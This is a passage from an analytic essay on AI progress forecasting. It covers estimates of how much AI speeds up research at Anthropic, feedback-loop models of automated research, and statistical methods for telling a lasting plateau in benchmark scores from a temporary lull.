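The rise is fast, but two measurements are too few to predict how it will continue. A straight line through them reaches 50% in February 2027 and 100% a year later. A logistic curve that starts at 1% in February 2026 reaches 50% as early as October 2026. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead research by mid-2027 and that research may be almost fully automated by the end of that year.

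If Claude led a quarter of research, that alone would not double the speed of research. Suppose the index measures the share of the original research budget that Claude has taken over, and that Claude's part now takes no time. With bottlenecks as strong as in Benjamin Jones's main example, research would go about 1.8 times as fast. For research to go ten times as fast, people would also have to work about 5.5 times as fast on the remaining 74%. Most of the gain would then come from Claude assisting people, which the index may not capture.

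Staff estimates are a direct attempt to measure that help. In a March 2026 survey of Anthropic's technical staff, the median estimated increase in output was fourfold. By November, according to Cotra, staff were informally reporting about twelvefold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, read strictly, the fourfold figure means Anthropic would be indifferent between using AI and having every technical employee work four times as fast without it, including in meetings, thinking and writing. The essay considers an increase that large very unlikely.

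In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already judged that an earlier survey about how staff used the company's models provided little evidence, because of its small sample, coarse questions and Anthropic's framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR's first trial with programmers gives another reason for doubt, since the developers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

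Changes in these estimates could be more informative than their level. If staff always overstate their uplift by the same factor, the ratio between two estimates is still accurate. A rise from four to twelve in about eight months would be roughly fivefold growth a year. But the comparison is weak because the March figure is the median of a survey and the November figure comes from informal reports.

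### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, researchers there must have become far more than twice as productive.

AI mainly speeds up gains in efficiency, not the growth of training compute. Suppose each used to supply half of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. If total growth doubles while training compute keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency must grow three times as fast as before. If training compute used to supply only a third, efficiency must grow 2.5 times as fast. Cotra settles on a range of 2 to 3, partly because AI may not be responsible for the whole acceleration.

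Finding more efficient methods takes both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that research speed depends equally on the two, so it rises with the square root of labour when compute for experiments is fixed. Making efficiency grow two to three times as fast then requires a four- to nine-fold labour uplift. With Greenblatt's weights, which slightly favour labour, the range is 3.5 to 7.4. Kwa gets 3.5 for a doubling of research speed because Kwa's calculation leaves out the step for training compute.

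Those figures apply only at the moment progress speeds up. Faster progress uses up easy ideas faster, so the uplift has to keep growing to hold the new pace. The growth equation shows by how much. The table assumes that efficiency would triple every year without AI, that AI makes it grow twice as fast, and that doubling research effort doubles the speed (λ = 1).

| Time at the faster pace | Uplift needed if λ/β is 1 | Uplift needed if λ/β is 2 |
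|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 |
| 3 months | 6.9 | 5.3 |
| 6 months | 12 | 6.9 |
| 12 months | 36 | 12 |

Cotra estimates that the present uplift is about 10, though substantially more or less is plausible. In the table, that corresponds to about five months at the faster pace if λ/β is 1 and ten months if it is 2. Cotra illustrates an uplift of 10 by imagining researchers who live through ten days for every day that passes outside. Giving each researcher nine assistants would usually produce a smaller uplift, because a team of ten rarely produces ten times as much as one person.

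Cotra notes that the figure of 10 agrees surprisingly well with the informal staff reports of 12. But the figure rests on the assumption that AI caused the doubling, so it cannot be evidence for that assumption. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, as METR guesses, it makes overall progress about 1.6 times as fast, which requires an initial uplift of only about four or five.

Anthropic's code output suggests a lower uplift. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Kwa's simplest formula converts these to uplifts of 1.6, 2.4 and 2.8. If the uplift kept growing at the same average rate, it would have reached about 4.6 by October, less than half of Cotra's figure. Including help with work other than code would raise this estimate. The estimate also assumes that code is as valuable as before, which probably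 makes it too high.

Future progress depends more on how fast the uplift grows than on its current level. By the code figures, it grows about threefold a year, which is just enough to sustain a doubled pace if λ/β is 2. If λ/β is 1, the uplift would have to grow ninefold a year. If it grows more slowly than required, Anthropic's AECI will still rise, but its slope will fall back towards the old one. The company would then resemble the laboratory in the earlier example that relied on AI alone, which progressed at a constant speed only while its tools kept improving.

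Cotra takes the opposite possibility more seriously, that each improvement in the models increases the uplift by more than is needed to keep the pace steady. Progress would then accelerate again, and a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation assumes that the acceleration compounds, but a single measured change from one steady slope to another is not evidence of compounding.

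### What the acceleration implies about diminishing returns

Davidson divides the feedback loop into three stages and asks what METR's report implies about each. Better models provide more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Diminishing returns to research effort affect the last stage.

Davidson's view changed most about the first stage. A moderate rise in capability seems to have produced a large increase in research labour, so AI is closer to automating research than Davidson had thought. This conclusion depends heavily on the redacted evidence that AI caused the acceleration.

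The second stage concerns whether a shortage of compute for experiments cancels the benefit of extra labour. Davidson argues that if the pace doubles without faster growth in compute, the strongest versions of this view are ruled out. In the earlier example with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, unlimited labour could at most double research effort. Cotra's first step requires efficiency to grow two to three times as fast, which is at or beyond that limit. But if AI is responsible for only 80% of the acceleration, the requirement is 1.9 to 2.3 times. That range starts just below the limit, so a bottleneck this severe would still be possible. Davidson also thinks compute could become a bottleneck later.

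How one interprets the evidence on the third stage depends on what one believes about the first. If progress has doubled in speed, people who doubt that AI has greatly increased research labour should conclude that each unit of research effort now produces more progress than they had thought. The next table keeps Cotra's assumption that effort rises with the square root of labour, and compares the extra effort with efficiency growth that is two to three times as fast as before.

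| Labour uplift | Increase in research effort | Efficiency growth per unit of effort, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 times | 1.4 to 2.1 times |
| 4.6 | 2.1 times | 0.9 to 1.4 times |
| 10 | 3.2 times | 0.6 to 0.9 times |

The same acceleration is compatible with rising or falling returns. If the uplift is 10, each unit of effort produces less than before, as the claim about linear progress requires, but AI has more than compensated. If the uplift is 2, research has temporarily become easier, perhaps because of reinforcement learning. Davidson thinks research did become a little easier, but that most of the acceleration came from AI labour.

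Davidson considers the report moderate evidence that progress would keep accelerating once AI did all the research, but thinks it could still go either way. If AI's speed-up of about 1.6 lasted, the strength of the feedback loop would be about 0.4 under the simple formula. That is at least twice Naam's estimate but well below the 1 needed for progress to keep accelerating on its own. Even with a loop that weak, Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast.

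## How to tell a plateau from a temporary lull

A plateau is a lasting fall in the rate of progress that begins when a method or its inputs reach a limit. A lull is a temporary fall, after which progress returns to its old trend or exceeds it. The two look alike while they are happening. Since 2023, people have taken several slow periods at the AI frontier for plateaus, but so far each has turned out to be a lull.

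### Slow periods since 2023

GPT-4 scored 126.2 on the ECI in March 2023, and no model beat it for almost a year. Claude 3 Opus then beat it by 0.3 points. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus took it, and the median lead has lasted about seven weeks.

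GPT-4's long lead partly reflects how large a jump it was. In Epoch AI's data, a version of GPT-3.5 from June 2023 scores 113, which is 13 points below GPT-4. That gap equals about a year and a half of progress at the rate of that time. The record stood still over the following year while other companies quickly caught up. Anthropic's Claude 2 scored 119.5 in July 2023, and less than eight months later Claude 3 Opus scored seven points higher. By December 2024 the record had reached 142.7.

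In November 2024, news reports claimed that scaling had hit a wall, because larger pretraining runs were yielding less than companies had hoped. The reports had identified a real problem with one method while another was taking over. OpenAI's main model, GPT-4o, seemed to have stalled, with successive versions scoring 128.8 in May, 129.1 in August and 129.4 in November. But in December o1 scored 13 points more than the November version, thanks to reasoning. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds it ironic that Epoch AI dates the faster trend to early 2024, when people were saying that pretraining was hitting a wall. Epoch AI also estimates that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by about 40% in October of that year. OpenAI's loss figures for 2026 show that pretraining recovered too.

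GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025, largely because they expected another leap like the one to GPT-4. Epoch AI responded by comparing the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and found dramatic gains in both. But it used the benchmarks that mattered in each period, so the comparison can't show which step was larger. On the ECI, which gives a clearer picture, GPT-5 scored 24 points more than GPT-4 but only 2.5 more than o3-pro, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. A gain of 2.5 points in two months is slightly above the trend. OpenAI had already released most of the improvement over GPT-4 in its earlier reasoning models.

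A real lull followed from August to mid-November 2025, when the ECI record rose by only 0.3 points. METR's time horizon for GPT-5.1 Codex Max was 18% longer than for GPT-5, while the trend implied an increase of about 80%. Five days after GPT-5.1 Codex Max came out, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, whose estimated horizon was almost twice as long. By 11 December the ECI record had risen to 155.1, which put it back on trend. The slow months from April to August 2026 ended in much the same way.

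These cases show that a few flat months are weak evidence of a plateau, but they can't show that the next slow period will end. According to Astral Codex Ten, three or four generations of technology raised the aircraft speed record, each taking over after the one before it levelled off. The last, ramjets, reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h, and nobody had enough reason to develop a successor. Someone who had seen the earlier pauses end would have wrongly expected this one to end too.

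### The jump with Claude Mythos Preview

A sudden gain is as hard to interpret as a pause. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. On Anthropic's own index, it represented about six months of progress. Todd considered four explanations for the jump:

- It could be a fluke, or Anthropic could be catching up with OpenAI.
- Anthropic could have made an unusually large increase in training compute.
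- Models could have learned general skills, such as planning and correcting errors, that help with tasks of any length.
- AI could have made Anthropic's researchers much faster.

Todd thought the first two most plausible. An outside conversion of Mythos's result to Epoch AI's scale gave about 161, close to the trend for the whole industry. The conversion used Anthropic's own scores, so it was not an independent measurement. The result was still a jump for Anthropic because the company had been behind the frontier. Its Opus 4.6 had scored 3.6 points less than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro.

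The evidence for a larger training run was that Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested a model about five times as large. If training compute also rose fivefold, the economists' figure of 15 points for each tenfold rise in effective compute implies a gain of about 10 points, more than enough to explain the six points between Opus 4.6 and Mythos on the converted scale. But a company that usually raises its compute fourfold a year would have made 14 months' worth of that increase at once. Unless it could do so again, progress would then slow, much as the record stalled after GPT-4.

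Todd doubted that AI help was the cause. Greenblatt had estimated that AI made Anthropic's researchers about 1.6 times as productive, which would make progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Todd suggested that the best test was whether METR would find an 80% time horizon of about six hours for Mythos, and whether the next models would also be above the trend.

The early results were mixed. METR did not find a six-hour horizon, but *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* points out that METR had tested a version from February or March, while Anthropic's index score came from the version it launched in April. The UK's AI Security Institute found a substantial gap between the two versions on some tests of hacking ability. Anthropic's next public model, Opus 4.7, scored only one point above Opus 4.6 on the public ECI, a smaller gain than the trend implied. In May, it would have been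 reasonable to conclude that the jump was a one-off.

By October, METR had found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. A larger training run may still explain part of the Mythos jump, since the data also fit a jump followed by a steeper slope. Distinguishing a one-time jump from a faster trend took six more months of models, several of them unreleased.

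### Why the start of a plateau is hard to see

The logistic curve shows how little a plateau changes the data at first. Let y be a point on the curve, K its ceiling and E the exponential that it follows closely in its early stages. The formula for the curve can be rearranged as

y = E × (1 − y/K).

The curve's percentage shortfall from the exponential therefore equals the percentage of its ceiling it has reached. The curve is 10% below the exponential at a tenth of its ceiling and 50% below at half.

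Suppose time horizons have been doubling every four months but are on a logistic curve with a ceiling of 400 hours.

| Months since the horizon reached a tenth of its ceiling | Exponential | Logistic curve | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 hours | 40 hours | 10% |
| 4 | 89 hours | 73 hours | 18% |
| 8 | 178 hours | 123 hours | 31% |
| 12 | 356 hours | 188 hours | 47% |
| 16 | 711 hours | 256 hours | 64% |

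METR's interval for the early version of Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, a more than sixfold range, so the measurement can be wrong by a factor of about 2.5 in either direction. The logistic curve falls that far below the exponential only after reaching 61% of its ceiling, which is past the inflection point and about 15 months after the first row of the table.

Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than this, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so their estimates share many of the same errors. Even so, a METR researcher thinks it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. METR also expects the uncertain human timings to inflate the horizons of the most capable models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by 30%, though the figure could be anywhere from 0 to 60%. An error that grows as models approach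 the limits of the test could hide the beginning of a plateau.

Looking at the growth rate instead of the level doesn't help much. At a tenth of the ceiling, the growth rate has fallen by only 10%, so the doubling time has risen from 4 months to 4.4. Changing the test tasks can have a larger effect. When METR expanded its task suite in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Its time-horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed.

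A sharp slowdown should be easier to detect than the gentle start of a logistic curve. Suppose the ECI has been rising by 15 points a year and the rate suddenly halves to 7.5. The scores have a standard error of about 2 points, which matches Epoch AI's intervals for recent record-setting models. An analyst fits a line to the scores of models released after the slowdown and tests whether its slope is significantly below 15 at the 5% level.

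| New models | Standard error of the slope, points a year | Chance of detecting the slowdown | Chance of a slope of 7.5 or less if nothing had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three over six months | 8.5 | 14% | 19% |
| Six over six months | 5.7 | 26% | 10% |
| Three over a year | 4.2 | 42% | 4% |
| Six over a year | 2.9 | 74% | under 1% |

With three releases over six months, the analyst would usually miss a halving of the pace. Even if the pace had not changed, there would be almost a one-in-five chance of a slope low enough to suggest that it had halved. With six releases over a year, the analyst would probably detect the slowdown. A longer period helps more than a larger number of models, since three releases over a year are more informative than six over six months.

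An analyst who knew when the slowdown began could do better by measuring how far the new models fell below the old trend line. Three releases would then be enough about two times in three, and six almost always. In practice nobody knows the date, and trying many dates until one fits makes false alarms more likely.

The slow period in 2026 illustrates the problem. Four models got nearly equal scores: GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7, April), Claude Fable 5 (162.5, June), GPT-5.6 Sol (161.1, early July) and Claude Opus 5 (161.6, late July). The trend implied a rise of about 3.5 points over those three months, but the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so these results did not rule out normal progress. The result also depended on which models were compared. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.6 points below GPT-5.5 Pro but 2.4 points above the standard version of GPT-5.5, a gain over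 11 weeks equivalent to about 11 points a year.

Record scores are also more likely than others to be lucky. If a model takes the lead with a score that luck has raised by two points, the next few models look like a stall even if they are slightly better. Fitting a line to the scores of many strong models reduces this problem, but the line also reflects how quickly other companies are catching up with the leader.

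### Predicting how long a trend will last

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, accepts that every exponential eventually levels off but argues that this is little help in predicting when. The best forecasts come from understanding the process behind the growth. An epidemic slows as it runs out of people to infect, for example, and an engineer can work out the top speed of a ramjet. For AI, the cost of building data centres is well understood, but how long researchers will keep finding new sources of training data is not.

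Alexander recommends Lindy's Law for processes that nobody understands. Under this rule, a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. This works if people observe the trend at a random moment. Someone who finds a geyser that last erupted 100,000 years ago should not expect an eruption within the hour, because it would be an extraordinary coincidence to arrive in the last hour of such a long wait, but a geyser that erupted ten minutes ago might well erupt again soon.

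Alexander dates the era of scaling to 2019, which gives a median of seven more years. The calculation uses a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a trend of age T lasts at least x more years is

T / (T + x).

With T = 7 and x = 2, the trend has a 7/9, or 78%, chance of lasting another two years and a 22% chance of ending sooner.

That figure depends heavily on which trend is meant. Alexander's rule counts time from the last change in the trend. The ECI's slope changed in 2024, and Anthropic's changed again in late 2025. The table applies the formula to each trend as of December 2026.

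| Trend | Age | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| AI improves through scaling | 7 years | 22% |
| The public ECI record rises by about 14 points a year | 2.2 years | 47% |
| Anthropic's index rises by about 29 points a year | 1.2 years | 63% |

All three figures could be right, because AI could keep improving but at a different rate. The second row is more relevant than the first to the question of whether progress will stay linear at its present pace. The rule also can't be used to predict whether progress will speed up or slow down when a trend ends. When one trend ended in 2024, progress sped up.

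Another weakness is that people don't ask about plateaus at random moments, but when the data flatten or when costs approach what companies can pay. We also know something about the process. Training compute cannot grow fourfold every year for much longer, and Nesov's account of spending limits puts a slowdown between 2029 and 2032, at or before Alexander's median. Alexander offers the rule only for people who distrust such models, and he admits that he doesn't know what a Pareto distribution would mean for AI.

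The essay's examples are selective too. It cites three failed forecasts, which are those of solar power, the logistic fit by Ge and colleagues, and the United Nations' repeated predictions that falling birth rates would level off. These failures show that such forecasts can be badly premature, but we can't tell how often without also counting the successes. Alexander's demand for an explanation is easier to defend. Anyone who predicts a particular ceiling for AI should be able to say which limit causes it and why progress would reach it then.

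### How recent forecasts turned out

Forecasts of AI progress have recently been too low more often than too high. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

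| Prediction | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| An 80% time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters | Reached in April 2026 |
| $90 billion in yearly revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic together by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
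| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics by about 2054 | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers | Seems to have solved one in September 2026 |

Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, projected only $38 billion in yearly revenue for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Overall, events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario. Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

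Todd attributes the misses partly to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster trend of 2024 would continue or progress would return to its earlier rate. Todd often predicted something in between, which was reasonable, but the faster trend continued. Todd also underestimated how quickly low scores can rise. When ability improves steadily, going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can be as large a step as going from 10% to 20%.

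Many of these errors probably have the same cause. Forecasters who expected the pace to fall back would have been too low on mathematics, programming and time horizons all at once, so the separate misses are much weaker evidence than they seem. They also all come from a period in which the pace held or increased, so we can learn little from them about how well forecasters would recognise a slowdown.

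Epoch AI reviewed another set of forecasts, for the end of 2025, and found that the median was mostly close. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the median was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. These forecasts were made over a shorter horizon than most of the ones Todd scored, which may be why they were more accurate.

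Forecasters can also overcorrect. In January, Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. By March, Cotra guessed that it would exceed 100 hours. METR's result for GPT-6 Astra was about 40 hours, on a different set of tasks. Unless a later model does much better, the year-end figure will be between the two forecasts and closer to the first.

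### Signs that distinguish a plateau from a lull

**Growth of inputs.** If companies keep adding chips, staff and experiments at the usual rate, a few slow months may only reflect the gap between two training runs or two generations of hardware. If these inputs grow more slowly, the slowdown should last until their growth recovers. If they keep growing for a year or more without the usual gains, that would suggest returns are falling.

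Companies publish little about their inputs, but the price of computing provides indirect evidence. According to Todd, it had been falling by about 30% a year, then rose by 30% in four months in early 2026. Rising prices suggest that companies and their customers still find more computing worth paying for, which would be surprising if AI had stopped improving. But they also make further growth more expensive, so they can precede a slowdown in inputs.

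**Agreement between unrelated measures.** A shortage of compute or ideas across the industry should eventually affect many kinds of ability, whereas a problem with one benchmark should not. Agreement counts only if the measures are independent. The ECI and METR's time horizon both rely heavily on programming, and two scores for Mythos came from the same data, so they were no better than one. Data points can also overlap. dprkay thinks that two of the unreleased models on METR's chart of Anthropic's progress are versions of public models from the same dates, which would make them less useful as separate evidence.

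When measures disagree, the slowdown may be confined to one kind of work. Naam converts the best public ECI score on 1 September 2026 into an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its own research tasks and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. If OpenAI's horizon grows as slowly over the next year as it did from June to October, while the ECI stays near its trend, that would suggest a plateau in messy research work that benchmarks don't detect. If OpenAI's horizon starts growing quickly again, the slow growth from June to October was a temporary lull.

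**Room left on the test.** Scores on a test that models have nearly mastered will level off even if the models keep improving. METR's old suite had 19 software tasks that take people more than eight hours, and Cotra notes that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. That left only five for testing whether later models could do something new. Giving older and newer models the same harder test can show whether the newer ones have improved.

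A test can also be too hard to show progress. In July 2026 Epoch AI introduced EBR-bench, in which models play a complex board game repeatedly, and found little sign that they learned from experience. That is evidence of a weakness, but a model can improve a good deal before its score on such a test rises. MirrorCode, in which models rebuild real programs from scratch, was more useful for tracking the pace of progress at that time, because the best model scored 56%, which left room for scores to rise or fall.

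Public scores depend on both the pace of research and how long companies take to release finished models. Suppose a company's best model improves by 15 points a year, and the company usually releases a model two months after finishing it. If safety tests or a chip shortage lengthen the delay to five months, its public score will fall 3.75 points behind the old trend, although research has not slowed. Once the delay stops growing, the public score will rise at the old rate again. If the delay kept growing, the public score would look like it had plateaued for much longer.

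The reverse can happen when a company shortens its delays or releases a model it had held back. In Kaplan's figures, Anthropic's best unreleased model in November 2026 was seven points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, or about three months at the company's recent pace. Such a gap is useful evidence mainly when the company reports it regularly, because a single figure does not show whether the gap is growing.

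The most direct test of whether researchers are running out of ideas is to hold training compute constant and measure how much better each year's methods perform. If the gains continue while frontier models stop improving, the likely cause is a shortage of compute or a delay in releasing models. If each gain takes much more research effort than the last, returns to research are falling, and more chips may only postpone the plateau.

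One weak year at fixed compute would not be enough to show a plateau, because a new method can make progress easier again, as reasoning did in 2024. The test also requires large training runs, since some methods help only at scale. Only the AI companies can run it near the frontier, and they have published few of the results. METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, according to Mowshowitz, but Anthropic redacted the details.
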